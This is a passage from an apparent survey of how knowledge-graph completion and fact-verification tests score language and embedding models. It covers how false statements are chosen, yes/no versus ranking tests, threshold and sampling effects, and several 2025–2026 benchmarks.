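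The closest match is *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of a method called SAT. The researchers trained a graph encoder so that its representation of each entity resembled a representation of the entity's written description. They then connected the encoder to Llama2-Chat-7B through a small adapter and trained only the adapter. They used one prompt template for both tasks, giving the model either a triple to label "True" or "False" or a question to answer briefly.

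| Dataset | Entities | Yes/no accuracy | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-S | 2,034 | 85.6% | 45.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 83.4% | 31.9% |
| FB15k-237N | 13,104 | 82.7% | 38.6% |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,182 | 82.6% | 52.5% |

The yes/no scores are within three points of each other, but the Hits@1 scores differ by as much as twenty points or more. YAGO3-10 has the lowest yes/no accuracy and the highest Hits@1, even though it has by far the most entities. SAT's yes/no accuracy on a dataset was therefore a poor predictor of how often it could supply the missing entity.

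The gap between the columns is again partly due to the form of the second test, which was closer to generation than to ranking. SAT was given no list of candidates and produced its three most likely answers. A right answer in fourth place or lower presumably scored zero, which may be why SAT scored higher than another model, RED-GNN, on Hits@1 on FB15k-237 (0.319 to 0.282) but lower on MRR (0.354 to 0.376).

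Liu and colleagues also gave both tests to GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, on the two smaller datasets. On FB15k-237N it did better than TransE, the embedding model from 2013, in both. On CoDEx-S the order depended on the test:

| Model on CoDEx-S | Yes/no accuracy | Hits@1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 19.6% | 0.232 |
| TransE | 72.1% | 21.9% | 0.354 |

GPT-4's reported accuracy may be slightly too high. Its reported precision and recall imply about 78% on a balanced test, which would still put it ahead of TransE. The difference in Hits@1 is small, and the tasks were different, since TransE only had to choose among the dataset's entities while GPT-4 had to write the right name.

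GPT-4 made a different kind of error on an example from FB15k-237N, where it reversed the relation in the question. It had to name someone who influenced Charles Dickens, and the prompt mentioned that Dickens had influenced Paul Auster and Leo Tolstoy. It answered "Paul Auster and Leo Tolstoy". The answer that counted as correct was William Shakespeare. A yes/no question about Shakespeare could easily have failed to reveal this mistake, because it would have supplied the right name.

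The study comes close to running both tests on identical triples. For the two smaller datasets, the number of facts to complete equals the number of true statements in KoPA's version of the yes/no test, so these are probably the same facts. But Liu and colleagues publish only totals, so readers can't tell whether SAT labels as true the same facts that it can complete, or whether it often labels a fact as true but fails to complete it.

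### Choosing from a shortlist

In their 2023 paper, Yao and colleagues planned to improve results by having a conventional model such as TransE pick the most promising candidates and the language model rank only those. Several later systems work this way and score far higher than KoPA.

One of them uses the same language model as KoPA, Alpaca-7B. *Beyond Prefixes* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) left the model unchanged and added trainable connections that let it use information about the surrounding graph. An embedding-based model, AdaProp, supplied 20 candidates for each question. The combined system, GMT, reached an MRR of 0.488 on FB15k-237 and 0.621 on WN18RR, compared with 0.243 and 0.277 for KoPA in the re-test. Because both systems use Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, its weakness as a language model cannot be the main reason for KoPA's low scores. However, much of GMT's performance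 comes from AdaProp's shortlist. AdaProp alone has an MRR of 0.417 on FB15k-237 and 0.562 on WN18RR, above ConvD on both.

*GS-Quant* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model information about the graph in a different way, by representing every entity as a sequence of four codes, each from a separate codebook with 1,024 entries. To find the codes, it first combines an embedding of the entity's place in the graph with an embedding of its name and description. It then finds the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts that entry from the combined embedding, and repeats the process on the remainder with each of the other codebooks in turn.

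Extra training objectives push the first codes to capture broad categories, such as "person", and the later ones finer distinctions, such as "artist". Xie and colleagues then add the codes to the language model's vocabulary as if they were new words and fine-tune the model to answer completion questions.

Each prompt in their system contains the incomplete triple, some related triples, a description and a list of 20 candidates with their codes. In a WordNet question about verbs related to "telephone", the candidates include "call" (the right answer), "dial" and "sampling frequency". The candidate lists come from CoLE, an older text-based model, and were released by the developers of another system, DIFT.

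The language model selects only one candidate. Xie and colleagues move that candidate to the top of CoLE's list and leave the others in order. The model is therefore answering a multiple-choice question with 20 options, and the rest of the ranking comes from CoLE.

GS-Quant with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has an MRR of 0.451 on FB15k-237 and 0.629 on WN18RR. The main version uses the smaller Llama3-8B and does slightly better, with 0.455 and 0.635. Both versions beat ConvD on both datasets, so the old claim that language models rank badly no longer holds for systems of this kind.

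To see how much the language model contributes, we can compare the full system with CoLE alone and with a version of GS-Quant that has no codes:

| System | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | FB15k-237 Hits@10 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLE alone | 0.389 | 0.294 | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.538 | 0.701 |
| Llama3-8B without codes | 0.404 | 0.303 | 0.584 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
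| Llama3-8B with codes | 0.455 | 0.386 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.594 | 0.712 |

The full system improves Hits@1 on FB15k-237 by about nine points over CoLE but Hits@10 by only two, because the model can raise Hits@10 only by moving a right answer from between 11th and 20th place into the top ten. It can't help when CoLE has left the right answer off the list.

More surprisingly, the middle row shows that without the codes, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B puts the right answer first hardly more often than CoLE does, although it can still read the names, descriptions and related triples. Most of the gain in first places appears only when it also receives the codes. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the model was asked which place contains Beverly Hills. It answered "Beverly Hills" without the codes and "Los Angeles" with them.

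GS-Quant's ranking scores therefore measure the shortlist, the codes and the language model together. They show that such a system can find missing facts well, but not how many of those facts Llama3-8B had learned from ordinary text. Xie and colleagues did not report a yes/no test either, so their results don't show whether a model that ranks answers well is also good at verifying facts.

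## How the choice of false statements sets the yes/no score

A model's accuracy on a yes/no test depends heavily on how plausible the false statements are. Safavi and Koutra (2020) measured this effect in *CoDEx*, though they tested embedding models, not language models, on three graphs drawn from Wikidata.

### Wrong answers proposed by models

Besides the usual random swaps, Safavi and Koutra wanted *hard negatives*, which are plausible enough that a model cannot reject them just because their parts don't fit together. They trained five embedding models and used each one to predict the objects of triples in the graph. A wrong answer became a candidate if the model ranked it in the top ten, it was the same type of thing as the right answer, and the resulting triple was not in the graph.

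Some of these candidates were probably true but missing from Wikidata. Safavi and Koutra therefore labeled every candidate for the two smaller graphs by hand and took negatives only from those they judged false. The negatives include the statements that Frédéric Chopin was a conductor, that American English is an official language of Lesotho, and that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO.

They then gave the five models the same true triples with three different sets of negatives. For the first set they picked the false object uniformly at random. For the second they picked it in proportion to how often it appears as an object in the graph's triples, and the third set was the hard negatives. The table shows accuracy, with one negative for every true triple:

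| Model | CoDEx-S random | CoDEx-S frequent | CoDEx-S hard | CoDEx-M random | CoDEx-M frequent | CoDEx-M hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 97.2% | 91.6% | 84.3% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| TransE | 97.4% | 91.9% | 82.9% | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ComplEx | 97.5% | 92.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| ConvE | 97.2% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% |
| TuckER | 97.3% | 91.7% | 84.0% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

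Accuracy was close to 100% on random negatives and 13 to 19 points lower on hard ones. By the earlier calculation, ComplEx's accuracy on CoDEx-S corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 3.9 on random negatives (97.5%) and about 2.0 on hard ones (83.6%). So sensitivity, like accuracy, depends on which false statements the test uses.

The ranking of the models also changed. On CoDEx-M, TransE came first on random negatives and last on hard ones. On CoDEx-S, RESCAL rose from joint last to first, but its lead over ConvE on hard negatives was only about seven triples out of 3,656. TransE's fall is better evidence that the ranking changed, because it finished almost three points behind the leader on a much larger test.

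Ranking candidate answers put the models in yet another order. ComplEx had the highest MRR on both graphs, while RESCAL, which did best on CoDEx-S's hard negatives, came fourth of five. Safavi and Koutra chose the models' settings separately for the two tasks, so the models compared are not quite identical.

The hard negatives were also somewhat unfair to these five models, since each one was a mistake that at least one of them had made. A language model makes different mistakes and might classify the same negatives more accurately, but KoPA's result is some evidence against this. KoPA's CoDEx-S test had the same number of true and false triples as Safavi and Koutra's, so it probably used their hard negatives. KoPA scored 82.7% on it, slightly less than RESCAL, an embedding model from 2011.

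### Four false statements about Chopin

The drop is easier to understand with a single example. Take the true triple (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, composer) and replace its object in four ways:

| How the tester picks the false object | Negative | How a model could reject it without knowing Chopin's occupations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | (Chopin, occupation, Senegal) | Senegal is a country, not an occupation |
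| Same type | (Chopin, occupation, racing driver) | Few people have this job, and Chopin died in 1849 |
| Often paired with the relation | (Chopin, occupation, politician) | The other facts about Chopin concern music |
| Proposed by a model | (Chopin, occupation, conductor) | Nothing obvious, since many composers also conduct |

Random negatives test vocabulary more than facts. Suppose a program applies the simple rule from Cornell and colleagues, which ignores the question's other entity (such as Chopin), and answers yes unless the rule rejects the candidate. If the rule almost never rejects a true answer, the program gets nearly all the true statements right and, on FB15k-237, 58.4% of the random negatives. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy is roughly 79%.

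Matching the type removes much of this advantage, but less of it when the types are broad. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false triple that places Kemp's thicket rat in the genus *Gliricidia*. Both have the type "taxon", a biological group, but *Gliricidia* is a genus of plants, so a model can reject the triple just by knowing that a rat is not a plant.

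The third negative, "politician", is a common occupation in Wikidata, so a model can't reject it for being rare, as it could with "racing driver". It can still reject it using general knowledge about Chopin. For "conductor", that general knowledge makes the false answer seem plausible, so the model needs specific knowledge about Chopin's career.

A tester may also want false statements that expose a particular misunderstanding. In *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) consider a model that should learn that a parent who gave birth to a child is the child's mother. Suppose it learns instead that every parent is a mother. It will call every father a mother. Random false statements will rarely reveal this, because a randomly chosen person is hardly ever the child's father. Liu and colleagues built test sets whose false statements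 match such overly broad rules, and existing systems did considerably worse on them than on the standard sets.

### When a hard negative turns out to be true

Hard negatives carry the opposite risk, because a good model's top ten "wrong" answers are especially likely to include true ones that were never recorded. In the Quebec example from Moon and colleagues, the model ranked eight places above the recorded answer. A tester who used all eight as hard negatives without checking them would have labeled seven true statements false.

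Such errors limit the score an accurate model can get. If one negative in ten is actually true, a model that judges every statement correctly will score only 95% on a balanced test, while a program that only looks up whether the graph records a triple will score 100%.

Checking by hand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Safavi and Koutra asked two other people to label 100 of their candidates, and on average these labels matched their own 89.5% of the time. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had said true and the other person false. The more worrying disagreements, where they had said false and the other person true, therefore affected about two candidates in 100.

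Their instructions also made some judgments stricter than ordinary usage. If a musician mainly known for singing also plays the guitar, the triple listing "guitarist" as an occupation counts as false. Annotators also had to mark a claim false if they found no clear evidence for it, which brings back a version of the closed-world assumption. A model can therefore lose points for an answer that many people would accept.

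Statements labeled "true" can also be false. One triple labeled "true" in the test sets of Ma and colleagues links the American football player Dat Nguyen to Texas A&M's team of 1930–1939, but Nguyen was born in 1975. Their system rejected the triple because of the dates, and this was scored as an error.

### Language models that agreed with almost everything

The embedding models in CoDEx had thresholds chosen to give the best accuracy. A language model that replies in words effectively sets its own threshold, and early results showed that this threshold could be very badly placed.

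In *KGValidator*, Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) gave models 150 triples from each of five datasets. A model could call a triple true or false, or say that it did not have enough information. GPT-3.5, relying only on its training, got 54% right on the CoDEx-S sample. Its precision and recall are consistent with it saying yes to 73 of 75 true triples and 67 of 75 false ones. Llama-2-70B nearly always answered "True", even when it was given relevant text and mentioned facts from that text in its explanation. Boylan and colleagues call this "unquestioned acceptance".

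A tendency to say yes explains only part of GPT-3.5's poor score. Its two rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.7, which means it poorly distinguished the true statements from the plausible false ones. Even the best threshold would have raised its accuracy to only about 63%. When Boylan and colleagues let it consult Wikidata and the web, its accuracy rose to 91%.

GPT-4 was already much less likely to accept false statements as true. It scored 85% on CoDEx-S without outside help, but only 59% on UMLS, the set of medical concepts. Statements in that set can be hard to judge, such as the one, labeled true, that an "age group" performs "social behavior". Alpaca-7B, a far weaker model, had scored 86.9% on UMLS after fine-tuning on text, presumably because the training examples taught it what the dataset counts as true.

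By 2026, some models made the opposite error and rejected many true statements. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted only 59.6% of the true triples from Wikidata5M-Ind, a dataset with many obscure entities. Its precision of 93.1% implies that it accepted only about 4% of the false ones. Its accuracy was 77.6%, and a better-placed threshold would have raised this to about 83%. GPT-4o may have treated unfamiliar statements as false. A test with only true statements would make GPT-3.5 look almost perfect and GPT-4o poor, and a test with only false ones would do the reverse.

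### What the studies of 2026 count as false

Recent verification systems do more than prompt a model for a true-or-false judgment, but researchers still create false examples in very different ways. Ma and colleagues built SHARP, an agent based on the language model Qwen3-Max that plans an investigation, searches Wikidata and the web, and gives a verdict. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes missing triples and uses the small language model Mistral-7B to judge them. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) presents GenVer, which turns each triple into a sentence and trains a classifier on both. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction*, Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy (2026) used GPT-4o to find links between concepts from 33 ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a field.

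| Study | False statements in the test | Human check of the negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | True triples with one entity replaced by another of the same type | Yes | Accuracy 87.1% and 93.6% |
| Ieng and colleagues | The system's own proposals, unless they match a removed triple | None reported | F1 0.68 to 0.91 |
| Cui | True triples with a random change | None reported | Accuracy 88.6% to 91.5% |
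| Hayouni and colleagues | 85 links that experts rejected and 500 random pairs | Only the 85 links | F1 0.890 |

These scores can't be compared with one another. TransE, for example, scored about 98% on the random negatives in CoDEx, about 81% on the hard ones, 85% to 87% in Cui's tests, and 66.4% on Ma and colleagues' version of FB15K-237. The data and training also differed between the papers, so the choice of negatives doesn't explain all of the variation. Within CoDEx, though, only the negatives changed.

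SHARP's negatives are the most carefully made of the four. Ma and colleagues removed any that evidence still supported, and tested three separate samples of 1,000 triples from each dataset. But SHARP's score is a poor measure of Qwen3-Max's own knowledge, because the agent could look things up. Without Wikipedia and web search, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 75.7% on FB15K-237 and from 93.6% to 80.5% on Wikidata5M-Ind. On one FB15K-237 sample, missing evidence or failed searches caused 37 of its 128 errors, while accepting a plausible falsehood caused 18.

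OMNIA's negatives should be fairly hard, because the system proposes triples by analogy. If two drugs inhibit the same virus, anything the graph records about one becomes a proposal about the other. Ieng and colleagues first removed a random fifth of each graph's triples. A proposal counted as true if it matched a removed triple and as false otherwise. On a sample of CoDEx-M, the system made about nine million proposals, of which 8,476 matched. Some of the others may well be true but missing from Wikidata.

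OMNIA's F1 scores also need a baseline. Half the statements in its test are true, so a program that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.67. OMNIA's 0.68 on a graph of economic and policy concepts is barely above that baseline, while its 0.91 on CoDEx-M is well above it. Much of that gain came from showing Mistral-7B similar triples from the same graph. Without them, its F1 was between 0.58 and 0.75 on the four graphs.

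Cui acknowledges that random changes can produce obvious mismatches. One negative treats Bruce Cohen, a person, as a film released in the United States, and GenVer scored it 0.0000003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another is that the film *The Grudge* was released in Buenos Aires. GenVer scored it 0.9998, which counted as a confident mistake, although the film may well have played there.

The ontology study shows most clearly how easy negatives can affect a comparison. Between them, two experts reviewed 429 links that GPT-4o had proposed, of which 344 were valid. Hayouni and colleagues added 500 random pairs of concepts as further negatives. They counted their system as answering "valid" for all 429 links and "invalid" for all 500 random pairs, which gives a precision of 80.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.890. The best of five methods based on concept similarity had an F1 of 0.581.

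Hayouni and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs inflate their F1, because plausible false pairs would have been harder to reject. If the system had wrongly accepted 100 of 500 harder pairs, its F1 would have been 0.79. The random pairs have an even larger effect on the comparison with the similarity methods, because they account for the system's whole lead. F1 does not count correct rejections of false statements, so the system would also score 0.890 on the 429 reviewed links alone, as would any program that said yes to all of them.

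AUC also depends on the random pairs. The system's AUC is 0.927 with them and would be 0.5 without them, since it gave all 429 links the same answer. Without them, the AUC of Sentence-BERT, the best of the similarity methods, fell from 0.673 to 0.500. Experts accepted 80.2% of the links GPT-4o proposed, which is more informative because it does not depend on the random pairs.

Another option is to use mistakes that occurred in practice. *AgentKGV* (2026) includes a test on a Korean company's knowledge graph that software had built from documents. People labeled every triple, and the 114 false ones are real errors caused by faulty extraction or by noise in the documents. These errors are closer than any artificial swap to what a graph's maintainer has to catch, but there are few of them. Because the test also has 337 true triples, a program that always says yes would get an F1 of 0.86. *AgentKGV*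 therefore also reports F1 for recognizing the false triples, on which the same program would score zero.

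## What ranking tests miss or exaggerate

When a test ranks the right answer against every entity in a graph, the tester doesn't have to choose false statements. The model also never has to decide whether any answer is good enough to accept, which makes ranking easier in one respect than yes/no fact checking, even though it looks harder.

### Questions that always have an answer

Testers make ranking questions from true triples, so every question makes sense and has an answer. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* that this makes the test miss a whole class of mistakes. From the triple (Einstein, born in, Ulm), the tester asks where Einstein was born and who was born in Ulm, but not where Ulm was born. A model can therefore give (Ulm, born in, Einstein) a very high score without hurting its test result.

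One popular embedding model, DistMult, makes this kind of mistake because of its formula. It represents the subject, relation and object as three lists of numbers, *s*, *r* and *o*, and computes

score = s₁r₁o₁ + s₂r₂o₂ + … + sₙrₙoₙ.

DistMult gives a triple the same score when its subject and object are swapped. If it gives a high score to the claim that Herbert Simon was nominated for the Nobel Prize, it must give the same score to the claim that the Nobel Prize was nominated for Herbert Simon. Anyone who uses the scores to fill gaps in a graph has to either add both triples, including the false one, or add neither and leave out the true one.

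Wang and colleagues therefore hid both entities, as in (?, born in, ?), and ranked all possible pairs for each relation. They compared the embedding models with RuleN, a simple program that learns logical rules from the graph. These are some of the results on WN18, an older WordNet dataset:

| System | Hits@10, one entity hidden | Hits@100, both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| RuleN | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| ComplEx | 94.8% | 87.7% |
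| DistMult | 93.7% | 9.7% |
| TransE | 90.8% | 31.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because 40,943 entities form about 1.7 billion pairs for each relation. But every system faced the same pairs, so their number alone can't explain why systems within five points of each other on the usual test were up to 87 points apart on the new one. For hypernymy, which links a word to a more general one, ComplEx's 100 highest-scoring pairs included 99 test triples and DistMult's included none. Gaps in the data don't explain this difference either, because DistMult's top 100 still had no correct pairs when Wang and colleagues also counted those that follow logically from recorded triples.

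A ranking question also reveals that the relation applies to the entity. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues removed this help by giving models an entity and asking which relations it should have. On a large Freebase dataset, RotatE, the best of four models at filling in missing entities, had an MRR of 0.80 on that task but only 0.40 when it had to find the relation. TransE fell from 0.67 to 0.10. The choice of questions may explain part of the drop, since the second test used only combinations of entity and relation that never occur in the training data.

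### FB14k-QAQ: a test with unanswerable questions

Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth (2021), in *Ranking vs. Classifying*, built a dataset in which the correct response is sometimes to give no answer. They randomly deleted 1,000 of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237. If Paris were one of them, the question (France, capital, ?) would still make sense, but none of the remaining entities would answer it. If France were deleted, a question about Marie Curie's citizenships would lose one answer and keep Poland and Russia.

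The training data contains only triples whose entities were both kept. Speranskaya and colleagues grouped the other facts into questions, each with all its remaining correct answers. They then added nonsensical questions, such as "What is the capital of Albert Einstein?", by pairing relations with entities of the wrong type. In the resulting dataset, FB14k-QAQ, half of the questions have at least one answer, about a quarter have lost all their answers, and about a quarter are nonsensical.

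Speranskaya and colleagues had a model answer each question by accepting every entity whose score was above a threshold, which could mean accepting none. They tried one threshold for all relations and then a separate threshold for each. They computed F1 on the pooled answers from all questions, so accepting any entity for an unanswerable question lowered precision. MRR has to skip the unanswerable questions, which make up half of the dataset, because they have no right answer to rank.

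They tested four embedding models, each in two sizes, with 64 or 128 numbers per entity. Five of the eight versions show the pattern:

| Model | MRR | F1, one threshold | F1, threshold per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE 128 | 0.321 | 0.134 | 0.204 |
| ComplEx 128 | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.190 |
| TransE 128 | 0.293 | 0.108 | 0.159 |
| DistMult 64 | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.184 |
| ConvE 64 | 0.263 | 0.157 | 0.189 |

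With one threshold, DistMult 64 had the highest F1 despite a fairly low MRR, while ComplEx 128 tied for second on MRR but had an F1 close to zero. ComplEx 128's F1 was 0.169 on questions that had kept all their answers, and adding the nonsensical ones lowered it to 0.017.

One nonsensical question asked which place has Meryl Streep as its currency. With a single threshold for all relations, ComplEx accepted "US dollar" and "euro", and ConvE accepted six countries. When each relation had its own threshold, ComplEx's threshold for this one was 1.0, the maximum. That blocked the wrong answers, but also any answer to a sensible question about a place's currency.

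ConvE also accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones on questions where its ranking was perfect. It correctly ranked Pacific first among the time zones for Marion County, but it also accepted Eastern, and with the separate threshold it added Mountain and Central. For the actor Thomas Lennon, the professions to find were screenwriter, film producer and comedian, and these were ConvE's top three once professions already in the training data were excluded. With the single threshold, ConvE rejected "comedian". With the separate one, it accepted "comedian" but also wrongly accepted "musician".

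Speranskaya and colleagues conclude that ranking "can be a misleading evaluation criterion for the actual completion task". Someone completing a graph has to decide which triples to add, and MRR does not show where to stop.

The evidence for this is strongest when all relations share a single threshold. With a separate threshold for each relation, ConvE 128 came first on both MRR and F1, and ComplEx made up most of its shortfall, so much of that shortfall came from scores that were not comparable between relations. The clearest remaining mismatch is TransE 128, which was joint second on MRR but last of the eight versions on F1.

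F1 also has problems here. The next profession on ConvE's list for Lennon was "writer", and accepting it would have counted as an error, even though a screenwriter is a writer. The scores also depend on the share of unanswerable questions, which the researchers chose.

They then modified TransE so that its scores would separate true from false more easily. TransE adds the numbers for the subject to those for the relation and measures how far the result lies from the object. With a single threshold, the permitted distance is the same for every relation. The new version, Region, learns a differently shaped acceptance zone for each relation. Compared with TransE 64, it raised MRR by 16.5%. F1 rose more, by 32.4% with one threshold and 36.8% with a separate threshold for each relation.

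Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found an even larger contrast in RotatE, which ranked the right answer first 78% of the time on their Freebase dataset. For a yes/no test, they paired true triples with highly ranked wrong answers of the right type and set a threshold for each relation. RotatE's accuracy was only 58% to 62%. Some of the "wrong" answers may be true facts missing from the dataset. But the two results suggest that RotatE often scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, with both scores on the same side of the threshold.

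### How ranking scores become inflated

Ranking against a random sample of entities raises the scores, as the imaginary model showed. Cornell and colleagues explain the effect with a short formula. If *H* of the graph's *N* entities score higher than the right answer, a sample of *n* entities will contain on average

n × H / N

of them. Suppose 100 out of 2.5 million entities score higher. The right answer then ranks 101st in the full list, but a sample of 500 will contain on average only 0.02 of those rivals, so the right answer comes first about 98% of the time. Cornell and colleagues found that full rankings gave results up to 40 percentage points lower than sampled ones.

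These numbers are close to those of ogbl-wikikg2, a Wikidata test set with 2.5 million entities whose standard test uses 500 sampled negatives per question. In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) used this test set to evaluate a baseline that ignores the subject of the question. To predict which language a person speaks, it ranks the candidates by how often each one is the answer to that relation in the training data. It reached an MRR of 0.23 on questions with a missing object, while TransE reached 0.43 on missing subjects and objects combined.

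The baseline does well because the sample rarely includes a plausible wrong answer. Wikidata has about 250 languages, so a sample of 500 entities has about a 5% chance of containing a wrong language. The right answer usually ranks first because it is the only language on the list. Across the whole test set, only about 10% of questions had any wrong candidates of the right type.

Douglas and colleagues then drew half of the negatives from entities that often answer the same relation, and TransE's MRR fell from 0.43 to 0.13. In another experiment, they gave all 535 relations the same label, so that TransE could no longer distinguish a question about someone's birthplace from one about their employer. Its MRR on the standard test fell only from 0.43 to 0.36.

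The samples are even smaller in inductive tests, where the entities are new to the model. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) describes ranking the correct answer against 50 random entities as the de facto standard. A simple baseline beat many other approaches under that procedure, and a more reasonable procedure gave significantly different results.

Sampling can work if the candidates are plausible. Cornell and colleagues used the training data to find entities likely to fit each relation and sampled from those. With samples a tenth the size of the full entity list, their estimates of MRR on FB15k-237 were off by less than 0.01, while estimates from random samples were off by more than 0.2.

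Ties can inflate scores even when every entity is a candidate. A program that gives every entity a score of zero would get a perfect MRR of 1 if the testing software listed the right answer first among ties. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that several published models had benefited from this rule. In one example, the model ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong candidates the same score as the right answer, so the right answer could have taken any of 8,521 places in the ranking.

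The ties came from a standard step in neural networks that sets negative values to zero. In ConvKB and a similar model, CapsE, this step set around 90% of the values to zero, so many different triples got the same score. Sun and colleagues instead placed the right answer at random among the candidates tied with it. On FB15k-237, CapsE's MRR fell from a reported 0.523 to 0.150, and ConvKB's from 0.396 to 0.243. Three models that rarely produce ties, ConvE, RotatE and TuckER, kept nearly the same scores. TuckER's was about 0.35, so CapsE dropped from well above it to well below it.

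In *MLMLM*, Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues (2020) ranked entities with the language model RoBERTa and used random placement for ties, although they found that ties were not a problem for their method.

### Asking a language model for everything it knows

Embedding models can only score the triples they are given, but a language model can also write its own. A tester can then see what the model leaves out and whether it stops when it should.

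Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built the BeQu benchmark on this idea in *Beyond Questions*. The prompt names an entity and asks the model to write all the facts it knows about that entity as triples, or to return an empty list if it doesn't know the entity. The benchmark has 10,000 entities chosen at random from Wikipedia, with filters for length and clarity. The main comparison of 20 models used 500 of them.

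For each entity, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's triples that these documents support. They also extracted triples from the documents, and recall is the share of those that the model's triples cover. Another language model, Gemma 4 26B, made both judgments.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
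| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 6.7% | 0.117 |

GPT-5.4 had the best F1, and no model had a recall above 35%. Low recall doesn't always mean that a model lacks the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at its low reasoning setting, but for only 15 at the high setting. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Much of the change came from the model answering more readily, which is similar to lowering the threshold in a yes/no test. Ranking a candidate set would hide this effect, because the model would always have to give an answer.

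Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 entities, including the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. The correct response to each was an empty list:

| Model | Invented entities described | Triples written about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

A ranking test would not show the difference between GPT-5.4, which returned an empty list for 78 of the invented names, and Llama 4 Scout, which did so for 9.

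The precision figures are probably too low, because an unsupported triple isn't necessarily false. Across all models, the documents contradicted only 7.0% of the triples, and the judge could not determine whether another 43.8% were true from the passages it was given. The contradicted triples do include clear errors, such as when GPT-5.4, in a preliminary run, gave the wrong architect and location for the Donald L. Conner House. The judge agreed with people on only 83% of a small sample.

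### When the answer is a whole list

A filtered ranking test checks only one right answer at a time, so a model could rank each German state first in turn and still be unable to list all 16.

Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, tested this ability on 37 relations with between 6 and 267 answers, such as the planets, the German states and the popes. They asked language models for complete lists. In some runs they also began the list themselves by writing one or more correct entries into the model's reply, which the model then had to continue. The table shows F1, in percent, for three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3 on relations with more than 50 answers:

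| How the list began | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entries supplied | 50.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| The usual first entry | 66.2 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| One random entry | 49.6 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Several entries in random order | 34.6 | 48.2 | 57.5 |

Models produced much worse lists when they were given several correct answers out of order. Gemma 3 12B usually lists all 16 German states in alphabetical order, but when it has to continue from nine random ones, it tends to leave out Bremen. The model has evidently learned that Bremen belongs on the list, since it includes it when listing the states alphabetically. Schrader and colleagues suggest that models learn such sets as ordered sequences because training texts usually present them that way. The effect was weaker on lists with fewer than 15 answers, where the 27B model scored 89.7 when given the usual first entry and 83.9 when given several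 shuffled ones.

Schrader and colleagues also examined the probabilities inside Gemma 3 12B while it listed the Formula 1 world champions. Three champions ranked high among the possible next entries, especially early on, but never first, so the model left them out of its list. A measure such as Hits@10 could have given the model credit for these drivers, even though a person reading the list would not have found them. The ranks are approximate because the researchers tracked only the first piece of each name, which other names can share.

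## When yes/no answers hide what a model can do: a mental-health benchmark

In most of the comparisons so far, models did better on yes/no questions than on tests where they had to find the answer. Several strong models showed the opposite pattern on a 2026 benchmark of mental-health knowledge. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 50.17% on yes/no questions, which is close to chance, and 65.58% when choosing among four options. Both tests covered the same drugs and diseases.

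### Four tests from one medical graph

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) built *MHGraphBench* from PrimeKG, a large knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, genes and other biomedical entities. They picked 42 psychiatric disorders, such as schizophrenia and panic disorder, and kept the triples that connect them to other entities through seven relations. This left 4,621 triples and 1,847 entities. Most triples link a disease to a gene or protein. Another 844 link a drug to a disease, as an *indication* (the drug treats the disease), a *contraindication* (the disease is a reason not to give the drug) or an *off-label use* (doctors prescribe the drug for the disease without official approval).

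Liu and colleagues built nine multiple-choice tasks from this graph and gave them to 15 models. Four of the tasks matter most here.

In the *fact check*, the model judges 4,000 complete triples, half of them true. To make the others, the researchers replaced one entity in a triple with another of the same type and kept the result only if it wasn't in the graph. In *relation prediction*, the model sees a drug and a disease and chooses one of four labels for the pair: indication, contraindication, off-label use or none.

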